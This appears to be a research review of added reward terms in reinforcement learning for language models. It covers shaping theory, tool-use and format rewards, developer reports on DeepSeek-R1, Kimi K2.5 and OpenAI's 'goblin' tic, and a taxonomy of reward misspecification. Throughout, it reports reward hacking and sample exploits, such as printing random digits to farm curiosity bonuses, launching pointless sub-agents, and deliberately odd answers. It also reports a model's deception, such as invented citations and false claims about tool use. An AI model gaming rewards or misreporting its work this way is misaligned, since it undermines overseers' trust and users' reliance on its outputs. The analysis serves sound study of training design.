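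The prediction depends on the model that writes the text, because another model might continue for longer from the same point. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend freezing the predictor during reinforcement learning. If it changes along with the policy, they write, the standard guarantee "no longer applies directly". Devlin and Kudenko's result for changing potentials still holds, however, if the shaping gains and losses cancel within each response, which they do when one version of the predictor scores the whole response. A predictor that changes only between batches therefore changes the size of the shaping rewards, but not which response has the higher total. Zhang and colleagues did not use the predictor in reinforcement learning, so whether it would speed up training is untested.

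Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, prove invariance for a learned controller that directs a frozen language model rather than writing text itself. The controller chooses among seven operations: observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise and submit. Their proof, like the sum above, uses no discounting and a final potential of zero.

They also prove that a bonus for particular operations can change which controller is best. For example, suppose an unnecessary check uses up the budget and lowers the expected quality of a finished draft from 0.80 to 0.78. With a bonus of 0.05 for checking, the expected reward is 0.83 with the check and 0.80 without it.

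In their experiments, Yi and Song set the potential to zero everywhere and trained the controller only on the quality of the final result. Training gave more weight to past runs that did better than other runs of the same task, so checking became more common only where it had accompanied better results. Quality rose by 10.0 percentage points on coding tasks and by 18.2 on an adapted customer-service benchmark. These gains may partly reflect quirks of the scoring procedure, which was used for both training and testing. They are evidence for learning from outcomes and did not depend on the shaping theorem.

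### Step rewards for formal proofs

In formal mathematics, a program can check each step exactly, which avoids one weakness of process rewards. A proof in the language Lean is a series of commands called tactics, and Lean reports which of them are valid. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) turned these reports into rewards. Every tactic in a successful proof received 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error received −0.05, and the tactic with the error and each one after it received −0.1.

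Kim and Yun subtracted the group's proof success rate from each of these rewards and added the result to GRPO's usual advantage at the tactic's first token, typically a command such as "apply". If half the proofs succeeded, a tactic in a successful proof got an extra 0.5, a valid tactic in a failed proof got −0.55, and an erroneous one got −0.6. A valid step in a failed proof could therefore never earn a positive step reward, which removes the simplest way to gain reward by padding. In a group where every proof failed, the extra advantages of −0.05 and −0.1 were the only signal, and they stayed small because Kim and Yun didn't divide them by their spread.

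They tested the method on two models. The table gives the share of problems that one of them, STP-Lean, solved within 64 attempts on MiniF2F and ProofNet, two sets of formal problems.

| Reward used in training | MiniF2F (%) | ProofNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7 | 19.1 |
| Outcome only | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| Tactics only | 56.8 | 17.9 |
| Outcome and tactics, each tactic credited with its own reward | 59.2 | 19.0 |
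| Outcome and tactics, with credit based on summed returns | 57.5 | 18.6 |

With STP-Lean, combining tactic and outcome rewards helped on MiniF2F and made no difference on ProofNet. With the second model, the combination beat outcome-only training by 0.4 points on MiniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet. Tactic rewards alone did worse than the outcome reward with STP-Lean but about as well with the second model, so it remains unclear whether rewarding correct steps can replace rewarding finished proofs.

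The last row concerns summed returns, which Kim and Yun found made training less stable. They argue that sums work poorly for proofs because later rewards can make up for a bad step. The difference of 1.7 points on MiniF2F supports their choice not to sum, but it comes from one model and doesn't show that the model exploited the sum. Average proof length stayed about the same under the outcome, tactic and combined rewards.

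Kim and Yun also interpret their rewards as potential-based shaping. In their idealised version, the potential is the chance that a partial proof can still become a valid one. This chance rises with each valid tactic and drops to zero at the first error. They call this a "normative model" and claim no guarantee for the rewards they used.

They were right not to claim a policy-invariance guarantee. Their rewards can be written as differences of a potential by setting the potential to zero at the end of a proof and working backwards. The bare theorem then has a potential of −5 in a successful proof with five tactics, but +0.4 in a failed proof with two valid tactics and three later ones. A true potential would assign each state a single number, whatever happens next. Any sequence of rewards can be rewritten backwards in this way, just as Forbes and colleagues could rewrite any curiosity bonus.

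Lean can check whether a proof step is valid, but not whether it is useful, as one failed attempt shows. The problem was to find all functions on the integers that satisfy a given equation. The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and then called a procedure for linear integer arithmetic, which can't handle an unknown function. That call failed and received the larger penalty. The substitutions were valid, so they received the smaller penalty, although they had brought the proof no closer.

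### Rewards that look one step ahead

A good step sometimes brings no visible progress until a later step builds on it. Suppose a model has to say whether two hidden coins match. It can look at one coin per call, and each call reduces the eventual reward by 10 percent. Guessing immediately has an expected reward of 0.5. After one look, a guess is still right only half the time, so the expected reward falls to 0.45. After two looks, the model can answer correctly and earns 0.81.

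If the reward for each tool call is the change it makes in the value of answering immediately, the first call gets −0.05 and the second gets +0.36. A learner that credits each call only with its own reward never makes the first call. If it also credits the first call with the second reward, multiplied by a discount factor, the first call becomes worthwhile once that factor exceeds about 0.14. With a factor of 1, the first call is worth −0.05 + 0.36 = 0.31, which is the total increase in the value of answering immediately, from 0.5 to 0.81.

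Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, tested this in a richer task. A learner had to identify a hidden target using tools of known cost and reliability, and could stop and answer at any point. They could calculate the best policy exactly. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and compared the transformers' choices with those of several known strategies in situations where those strategies lead to different choices.

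Transformers trained only on the outcome reward came closest to the best policy. Those trained on the immediate gain in information, minus the cost of the call, came closest to a short-sighted strategy of valuing each call as if it were the last. With potential-based shaping added to the outcome reward, the learned policy stayed close to the best one, even though the individual step rewards included a deliberate disturbance.

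Wu and colleagues' condition for safety is that, in every situation, each action that is best under the process reward must also be best under the outcome reward. They then varied the credit discount, which sets how much credit an action receives for later progress. As the discount rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the learned policies switched from mostly short-sighted to mostly optimal choices. The condition held in all their test situations from 0.95 upwards, and raising the discount further changed little. In these tests, the same step scores trained either a short-sighted policy or a nearly optimal one, depending on how the program assigned credit.

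They repeated part of the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained language model, using tool descriptions in ordinary English. Outcome rewards again led to nearly optimal choices and one-step rewards to short-sighted ones, even when the researchers reworded the descriptions. They did not test the potential-based reward on this model. The evidence that shaping avoids short-sighted choices therefore comes from small transformers, a known environment and a potential designed to preserve the best actions exactly. The experiment did not include the errors that a potential learned from examples would contain.

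### When a model stops using its tools

Researchers use tool-use rewards because a model trained without them can stop using its tools. In *ParaVT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long videos. The model sees an overview of still frames and can request a closer look at any stretch of the video. After supervised training on examples, it made an average of 2.5 requests per response. The researchers then trained it with GRPO, using rewards for accuracy and format. By step 7, the number of requests had fallen to zero.

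The accuracy reward did little to encourage the model to keep requesting closer looks. The overview often contained enough information to answer the question, so responses without a closer look scored about as well. The average score across six tests was 59.7 percent before this training and 59.9 percent after.

Yang and colleagues first tried penalizing the model for skipping the tool. The model kept making requests, but its format reward stayed low because, under random sampling, it often left out closing markers or used the wrong kind of marker for a request. A program can't read or run requests with these errors. The penalty changed how often the model tried to use the tool but didn't fix its formatting.

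Their final method combined three measures. A stronger format reward penalized unclosed reasoning, and a tool reward gave credit for well-formed requests. The third measure changed the task instead of the reward, by giving each question a random number of overview frames, from 4 to 64. With only four frames, the model often needed a closer look to find the answer, so the accuracy reward also encouraged tool use.

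| Training | Requests per response | Format reward | Average of six test scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 2.50 | 0.13 | 59.7 |
| GRPO with accuracy and format rewards | 0.02 | 0.13 | 59.9 |
| GRPO with the stronger format measures | 0.19 | 0.35 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with random numbers of frames | 1.36 | 0.10 | 59.4 |
| Full method | 0.21 | 0.41 | 60.9 |
| Full method without the tool reward | 0.04 | 0.33 | 59.7 |

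The tool reward seems to have helped, since removing it cut requests by four-fifths and lowered the average score by 1.2 points. But among the GRPO runs, the one with the most requests had the lowest score. The counts in the table come from training, where the program samples responses randomly, and they badly understate tool use at test time. When the finished model always chose its most likely next token, it used the tool on more than 99 percent of questions in every benchmark.

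Under the published settings, a response could earn up to 1.45 points for perfect format, while a correct multiple-choice answer earned 1. But when Yang and colleagues rewarded format alone for 160 steps in a separate trial, the format score stayed at 0.13. They suspect that the model needed the accuracy reward to improve its format too.

They also applied ordinary GRPO to an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was less prone to using tools. Its output format stayed almost perfect, but it made no tool calls in 520 steps. A reward for tool calls can't help such a model unless it sometimes makes one, just as the learner beside the locked door can't learn the value of opening it without ever doing so.

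*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) identifies another reason why training can discourage tool use. In the training method it examines, every token in a response gets the same credit or blame for the final answer. Suppose six of eight attempts succeed, each attempt has three turns, and successful attempts use 20 tokens per turn on tool calls while failed ones use 30. Each token in a successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.58, and each token in a failed one gets −1.73. Summed over all tool-call tokens, the credit is about 208 and the blame about 312. Training then discourages tool calls on balance, even though most attempts succeeded and some calls in the failed attempts were useful.

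Failed calls make the imbalance worse because models tend to try again after an error, which adds tool tokens to attempts that are already likely to fail. Many programs also average over all tokens in a batch, so long failures count for more than short successes. In the experiments, this weighting turned the overall credit for tool tokens from positive to negative in 73.6 percent of batches. The rate of tool use stayed broadly stable during the decline, but fewer calls ran successfully.

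The proposed remedy includes a small correction that works like a tool bonus. If the average advantage of the tool tokens for a prompt is negative, the method adds the same amount to each token to raise the average to zero. In the example, it adds 0.19, so the tool tokens in failed attempts still have an advantage of −1.54. A second correction compares the average reward of attempts with and without tools and favours whichever did better on that prompt. The method also trains the model to reproduce tool calls from earlier successful attempts. Together, these changes raised average accuracy on six reasoning tests by 4.61 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.61 points for a 3-billion-parameter model.

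Unlike a fixed bonus, the correction disappears when the credit for tool calls is already positive. But it still assumes that the negative credit is a mistake. If a tool is useless for a question, the model can learn not to call it only from the comparison with direct answers.

### When a model uses tools too often

Outcome rewards can also lead to more tool use than necessary. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied models that could search for information or run Python. The reward depended on accuracy and format, with no bonus for using a tool. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 90.2 percent without tools before training. After GRPO training with tools, it scored 90.8 percent and made 1.08 calls per problem. The calls added time and expense but did not lower the reward, so training did not discourage them.

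A flat penalty per call would deter wasteful calls but could also deter necessary ones. Suppose a model can answer a hard question 20 percent of the time with three searches and never without them. If a correct answer earns 1 point and each call loses 0.1, searching scores 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 on average, which is worse than the 0 for giving up.

Chen and colleagues make the penalty depend on difficulty. For each question, the model writes 16 responses, at least two of them without access to tools. If d is the share of responses that are wrong, the program multiplies each response's reward by

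d + (1 − d)ε,

where ε is 1 for the smallest number of calls that led to a correct answer and falls with each extra call. Suppose ε is 0.5 for a particular response. If 12 of the 16 responses are correct, that response keeps 62.5 percent of its reward. If only one is correct, it keeps 97 percent, so the model can still afford to search when a question is hard.

Unlike subtracting a penalty for calls, multiplying always keeps the reward for a correct mathematics answer above zero, so it can't fall below the reward for a wrong one. Oddly, the same factor also shrinks the −1 penalty for a badly formatted response when that response contains many calls.

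On questions that required looking up facts, the 7-billion-parameter model made 2.08 calls with this method, down from 2.87 under GRPO. Its average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, rose from 46.8 to 51.6. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 60.2 to 63.5 percent, but calls also rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99. The model still made about one call per problem on GSM8K, where it had needed tools least. The method also changed how much weight individual tokens received during training, so the penalty may not account for all of the accuracy gains.

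### Rewards for exploring

Some designers use curiosity bonuses to get models to try tools. Yang and colleagues note that Pixel Reasoner, a model that can perform operations on images, received one because it tended not to adopt new visual operations. Such a bonus has the same purpose as a tool reward, and the model can collect it without using what it sees. ParaVT avoids this problem by randomizing the number of frames in a setup where a closer look earns no extra reward unless it leads to a better answer. However, this approach requires the designer to find a way to make the tool necessary.

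A language model with tools can also create its own noisy-TV problem by generating random output. Suppose it receives a prediction-error bonus of −log p for each character a tool returns, where p is the probability a second model assigned to that character. A one-line program that prints 100 random digits earns 100 × log 10, or about 230 points (using natural logarithms), and training the second model cannot reduce this. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, printing digits is worth more whenever the weight on the bonus exceeds about 0.0043. A count bonus for new text would fail in the same way, because a model can keep producing strings it has never written before.

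This trick does not work on the information reward in Wu and colleagues' task. The reward measures what a call reveals about the hidden target, and random digits reveal nothing, so a call that returns them earns only the penalty for making it. But their learners still became short-sighted when each call was rewarded only for its own gain. Rewarding relevant information therefore avoids encouraging useless surprises, but the model can still miss two clues that are valuable only together.

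Rewards for diversity can favour errors more directly, because a question usually has one correct answer and many wrong ones. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for an answer that nobody else in its group of eight gives. On a hard question, where nearly all serious attempts make the same mistake, a deliberately odd answer can earn more on average than a serious attempt, just as a well-formatted guess could under a format reward. If all eight responses give different odd answers, they all receive the bonus and the group looks diverse, even though none of them is a serious attempt.

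## What developers report from training released models

Most of the language-model experiments so far tested a particular reward on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Developers' reports describe much larger training runs, which produced models that people went on to use. But developers seldom train a full-size model twice to isolate the effect of one reward, and they choose which problems to publish.

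### A format reward worth as much as a right answer

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, from a base model with 671 billion parameters, using only reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic problems. The second, R1, also learned from written examples and additional rewards.

R1-Zero was trained with two equally weighted rewards, both computed by a program. The accuracy reward was for a correct final answer or code that passed its tests, and the format reward was for putting the reasoning between two markers. DeepSeek wanted the markers so that people could find and analyse the reasoning, not to speed up learning.

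If each part is worth 1 point, a wrong answer in the right format earns half as much as a right answer in that format. Even so, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. The likely reason is that the format is easy to learn. Once all 16 responses in a GRPO group use the markers, the format reward adds 1 point to each and no longer affects their relative scores. DeepSeek doesn't report a run without this reward, so the result shows only that such a large term didn't prevent this model from learning.

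The format reward did not teach R1-Zero to follow formatting instructions in general. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model produces output in a requested form, the base model scored 58.6 percent, R1-Zero 46.6 and R1 83.3. DeepSeek links R1's high score to instruction-following data in the last stages of training.

### Keeping the reasoning in one language

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so when training R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. If the target is English and 950 of 1,000 words are English, the reward increases by 0.95.

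DeepSeek compared training with and without this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that also mixed languages. Without the reward, the mixing gradually got worse, and with it, the language stayed consistent. Mathematics scores were similar in both runs, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek kept the reward anyway, because people prefer reasoning they can read.

The coding loss may have come from the way GRPO rescales rewards. The language reward is at most 1 point, so if a right answer gives 1 point for accuracy, the language reward can't lift a wrong answer above an equally well-formatted right one. But if all 16 responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, their rewards may differ only in language. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a difference of 2 percentage points in the share of English words can then count as much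 as the difference between right and wrong answers in another group. DeepSeek did not test this explanation.

It is also unclear how much the reward reduced language mixing in the released R1. DeepSeek removed mixed-language reasoning from the examples it used in the next stage of training, which probably reduced the mixing too.

### Learned rewards that DeepSeek limited or avoided

No program can check the answers to general requests, such as writing tasks, so DeepSeek trained a reward model to score how helpful a response was. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the training data by comparing each pair of responses four times, and DeepSeek kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear average preference. DeepSeek also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers. Strictly speaking, the resulting score is a proxy for the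 task itself and not an added term, but DeepSeek trained the same model on both this score and the rewards for reasoning.

As DeepSeek trained with the helpfulness reward, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell, which DeepSeek calls reward hacking. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer use could lead to hacking. This is the reverse of annealing, since the risky reward is added late and the model has little time to exploit it before training ends.

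The Codeforces result is weaker evidence of hacking than it looks. The model may have learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, or it may have become more helpful on general requests while losing some coding skill. To tell which happened, DeepSeek would need people to rate the responses that the reward model scored highly.

DeepSeek also lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Individual steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, DeepSeek writes that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the reward model takes more computing power and complicates training.

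DeepSeek gives no figures for these attempts and says the failures don't prove the approach can't work. The objections are weaker for Lean proofs, where a program defines the steps and checks each one exactly. DeepSeek found process reward models good at ranking finished responses and helpful in guided search. Neither use trains the model on the scores, so it can't learn to exploit them.

### Rewards for launching sub-agents

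Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports a case in which the developer expected an added term to invite hacking and designed a second one to prevent it. The model can act as an orchestrator, which divides a task among sub-agents that work in parallel. During training, the sub-agents stayed fixed and only the orchestrator learned. Its reward was

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf,

where r_perf is the task reward. The first term, r_parallel, rewards launching sub-agents. Moonshot added it to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator falls back on doing all the work itself. But an orchestrator can collect this reward by launching many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism". The second term, r_finish, therefore rewards the share of subtasks that the sub-agents complete. Moonshot reduced both weights to zero during training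 so that the final policy would optimise the task reward.

The second term closes only part of the loophole, because an orchestrator can still ask 20 sub-agents the same trivial question and expect all of them to finish. Moonshot's other safeguard was to limit *critical steps*, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. The table shows the critical steps for an invented task with four searches of 10 steps each, excluding the final answer.

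| Plan | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator does all four searches | 40 | 40 |
| Four sub-agents do one search each | 41 | 11 |
| The same, plus 16 pointless sub-agents with 10 steps each | 201 | 11 |
| Four sub-agents split the work unevenly, taking 37, 1, 1 and 1 steps | 41 | 38 |

The 16 pointless sub-agents don't change the number of critical steps, so counting those steps doesn't penalize them. Annealing λ₁ and λ₂ to zero removes the incentive to launch them but doesn't penalize them either. If they don't lower the task reward, plans with and without them earn the same reward, so behavior learned early in training can persist.

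An independent test, *SwarmBench* (2026), is consistent with this. It measured how many sub-agents different models ran at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. The test covers finished models, so it can't establish that the launch reward caused K2.5's heavy use of sub-agents. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B also ran far more than most models.

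Moonshot reports that accuracy and parallelism rose together during training. On broad search tasks, using sub-agents instead of a single agent raised the F1 score from 72.8 to 79.0 percent and cut the time by a factor of up to 4.5. According to Kimi's announcement, reaching a given score took 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps. These figures compare a swarm with a single agent. Measuring the effect of the added terms would require comparing swarms trained with and without them.

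Moonshot also trained on tasks that were hard to finish one step at a time within the limits on reasoning steps and tool calls. The task reward therefore favoured delegation too, much as having few video frames made a closer look worthwhile in ParaVT. *Kimi K2.5* doesn't separate this effect from the launch reward's effect.

The review *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) finds that the public material lacks the detail on the optimiser, data and comparison runs needed to reproduce the result. It describes r_parallel as a reward for genuine speed-up, whereas Moonshot calls it an "instantiation reward" for launching sub-agents. The difference matters because a speed-up reward would give nothing for most pointless launches.

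*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a system for research tasks that learns to delegate using only final outcomes. It measures speed-up but doesn't reward it, so training gives the system no direct incentive to inflate the measure. But the system can't serve as the missing comparison for Kimi K2.5, because its training also updates the sub-agents, whereas Moonshot kept Kimi K2.5's sub-agents fixed.

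### A personality reward that spread odd vocabulary

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures to a reward for style. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose prompt asked for playful language and enthusiasm for knowledge. OpenAI used a reward to encourage this style in training, but the reward also tended to favour responses that mentioned these creatures.

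The habit first became clear in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, so OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52 percent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

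After a larger increase with GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to outputs with these words.

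This comparison rules out differences between tasks, but not other differences between the responses. Responses with goblins may also have been more playful in general, in which case they would have scored higher even if the word itself had no effect on the reward. Either way, training would have made goblins more common.

The spread to other conversations is harder to explain from the reward alone, because OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. For example, if they doubled from 10 to 20 per thousand responses with the prompt, they might have doubled from 1 to 2 per thousand without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the personality training.

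Policy invariance doesn't protect against this kind of transfer. Conversations with and without the Nerdy prompt are different states, and no response leads from one to the other. A reward in Nerdy conversations therefore can't change which responses are best elsewhere. But the same neural network generates the responses in both kinds of conversation, so an update that makes goblins more likely in one can make them more likely in the other.

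OpenAI also reports that a rewarded habit can enter the training data of later models when developers reuse model outputs as examples for supervised training. It found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking used creature words less often. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its programming tool.

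The fall in GPT-5.4 Thinking can't be used to isolate the reward's effect, because withdrawing the personality also removed the prompt that encouraged playful language. OpenAI doesn't give the reward's weight or report results for an otherwise identical model trained without it. The evidence that the reward was a cause is the comparison of outputs and the parallel rise during training. This evidence is fairly strong, but it doesn't establish how much of the spread came from shared weights and how much from reused data.

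### Failures that developers have not traced to a reward

Goblins were easy to count and did little harm, so this failure was easy to find and publish. Other failures are harder to trace to a particular reward. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) estimates that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6 percent of real use, based on automated monitoring of its reasoning. Deception here includes reward hacking, invented citations and false claims about which tools the model ran. This combined rate doesn't identify the rewards behind any of these behaviours.

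In a test that removed the images from questions about charts, GPT-5.2 Thinking invented answers more often than earlier models. OpenAI found that this was partly because the prompts had strict output requirements, such as a single integer. The model followed the required form instead of admitting that the image was missing. A format reward in training could produce the same behaviour, but OpenAI's explanation concerns only the wording of the prompts.

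OpenAI also tests newer models for "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a deceptive behaviour it found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Either a reward for tool use or a penalty for missing citations might encourage such behaviour, and the label alone doesn't distinguish between them.

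## Whether added terms are a separate type of reward error

A developer who traces a failure to an added term still has to decide what to change. Lowering the term's weight should fix the problem if the weight was simply too high, but if the mistake lies elsewhere, it may remove the term's benefit without correcting the mistake.

### Three types of reward error

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) divides reward errors into three types. It compares the proxy reward that a learner trains on with the true reward that the designer has in mind. In the main example, a program controls some of the cars in a traffic simulation. The designer wants short commutes, and also little acceleration in order to keep carbon emissions down.

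In *misweighting*, the proxy covers the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong, for example by penalizing acceleration too little. In an *ontological* error, the proxy uses a different consideration to capture the same concept, such as high average speed instead of short commutes. In a *scope* error, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

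Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies across four simulations: traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of very different sizes on these proxies. With five of the proxies, larger networks earned less true reward, and with four of those five, the drop came abruptly at a certain size.

| Type of error | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
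|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the reward measured speed instead of commute time, small networks let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. Stopping the car left its passengers stuck but raised the average speed, because highway traffic no longer had to slow down for it.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The learners were small by current standards, and four hand-built examples can't establish how dangerous a type of error is in general. The count also depends on what the experimenter varies. Pan and colleagues recorded no misalignment for a Riverraid proxy that penalized jerky movement too little, but training on it for longer eventually lowered the true reward. The classification is still in use, though, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with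 Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites it unchanged.

### Where other classifications put added terms

Pan and colleagues did not treat added terms as a separate type of error, and most later surveys don't either, because they sort failures by something other than the purpose of the reward. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists six categories, including tampering with the reward and exploiting bugs, but none for added terms. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking in large models, sort failures by what the model exploits: surface features of its output, shortcuts in its reasoning, weaknesses of the judge, or the environment, such as the files that contain the tests. They put formatting exploits in the first group, with flattery and long-windedness. A program that special-cases easy tests would probably count as a reasoning shortcut,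 so their scheme separates two failures that both come from added terms.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts cases into two overlapping groups by whether the reward or the environment needs repair, and says the boundary between them is fuzzy. ParaVT changed both the reward, by adding credit for tool calls, and the environment, by varying the number of video frames.

In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closer to treating added terms as a class. They discuss rewards for format, length, style and step-by-step progress under "reward shaping", and cover "reward hacking" separately. Step rewards appear under both headings, as a way to speed up learning and as a cause of hacking when a program adds up the step scores. Yang and colleagues call the two topics "fundamentally coupled", because each added component gives the model something new to exploit.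 This is a fair warning about most terms in use, but it is too strong for a potential-based term and a learner that reaches the best policy. Their group is also broader than the class of added terms, since a designer may want short answers or a certain style for its own sake.

Bahrpeyma separates terms that designers add to a task reward from rewards that replace it. This distinction is between methods rather than errors, but the three types don't account for it. In the traffic example, speed replaced commute time. An added term leaves the task reward in place, so the learner can still earn reward by doing the task.

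### The case for misweighting

The simplest argument against treating added terms as a separate type of error can be inferred from Pan and colleagues' framework, though they do not make it themselves. The combined reward is 1 × R + w × F, where R is the task reward, F is the added term and w is its weight. The designer wants 1 × R + 0 × F. The two rewards differ only in the weight on F, so any positive w is too large. On this view, a noisy-TV bonus and a careless format reward are the same type of error with a different F.

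Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use a similar formula for a narrower problem. They study proxies that mix the true reward r with the value function V*, weighted 1 − β and β, and call β the degree of conflation. Such a proxy rewards the learner for being in a promising state, as if that were a goal in itself. They trace the problem to sources that include hand-written shaping and learning a reward from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream, for example, may dislike vegetables and only want to stay healthy.

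Pan and colleagues' own usage makes it harder to argue that added terms are a form of misweighting. They define misweighting as covering the same considerations in the wrong proportions. One of their COVID proxies left out political cost, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero, and they classed this error as ontological. An added term is the reverse case, with a positive weight in the proxy and a weight of zero in the true reward, so for consistency it should be ontological too. A defender of the reduction to misweighting can reply that this is only a convention about how to treat zero. In practice, it matters more whether a small enough weight always removes the harm.

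### How small the weight has to be

For the best policy, a small enough weight does remove the harm under fairly mild conditions. Suppose the total bonus that a policy can collect lies between 0 and B, and every policy that isn't optimal for the task loses at least Δ in task return. Let J* be the best possible task return. An optimal policy then earns at least J* under the combined reward, because its bonus can't be negative. Any other policy earns at most J* − Δ + wB. No suboptimal policy can therefore be best if

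w < Δ/B.

This bound follows directly from the definitions, without any theorems about shaping. It has to compare deterministic policies, because a random policy can err so rarely that its loss is arbitrarily small, which would make Δ zero. This restriction loses no generality in a finite Markov decision process, provided the bonus depends only on the current step.

In the two-cell example with a goal worth 4, finishing earns Δ = 3.6 more task reward than looping, and the one-sided bonus for looping is B = 5.26. Any bonus weight below Δ/B ≈ 0.68 is therefore safe. The exact limit is higher, at 0.84, because finishing also earns some bonus.

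The gap is much smaller in many tasks. Suppose the only task reward is 1 point for reaching a goal 50 steps away, with γ = 0.99. The direct route is worth 0.605 and a route with a two-step detour is worth 0.593, so Δ is at most 0.012. If the bonus can be as high as 1 point per step, B is 100, and the weight must be below 0.00012. At that weight, even a learner that collected the full bonus forever would gain only 0.012 points from it. An untrained network's value estimates can easily be wrong by more than that, so the bonus would give the learner almost no guidance.

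A designer who accepts a slightly worse policy can use a larger weight, because the best policy under the combined reward loses at most wB on the task. In this maze, accepting a 10 percent loss would allow a weight of 0.0006, which is still tiny.

Format rewards have the same problem. In the earlier example, where serious attempts succeeded 5 percent of the time, the weight had to be below about 0.05. If the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, the weight has to be below about 0.001. The safe weight is therefore smallest where the model most needs an extra reward to learn from.

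Marklund and colleagues prove that no fixed degree of conflation is safe everywhere. Their example has three states. In the common state, the learner's attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can go to the goal, which gives M points and returns it to the common state. They judge a policy by its average reward per step.

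With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, always moving on earns an average of 0.97 points, while staying in the intermediate state earns −1, the worst possible result. If each step in the intermediate state also earns a bonus of more than 1.99 points, about 2 percent of the goal's reward, the best policy under the combined reward is to stay there forever. With M = 10,000 and ε = 0.0001, a bonus of 2 points, only 0.02 percent of the goal's reward, is enough.

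Their theorem states that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads the learner to this worst result if M is large enough and ε is small enough. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the bound gives a safe weight for a particular environment, while the theorem allows the environment to be chosen after the degree of conflation is fixed. A designer can use the bound only with some knowledge of Δ, which usually means already knowing a good deal about the solution.

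Marklund and colleagues expect problems when a learner can rarely return to the rewarding states but can easily return to promising states that earn little. They cite a learner in Montezuma's Revenge, trained on a reward learned from people, that stayed at the top of a ladder instead of using it to fetch a key. They acknowledge that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real rewards, so the theorem covers only their three-state example.

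### The case for a separate type

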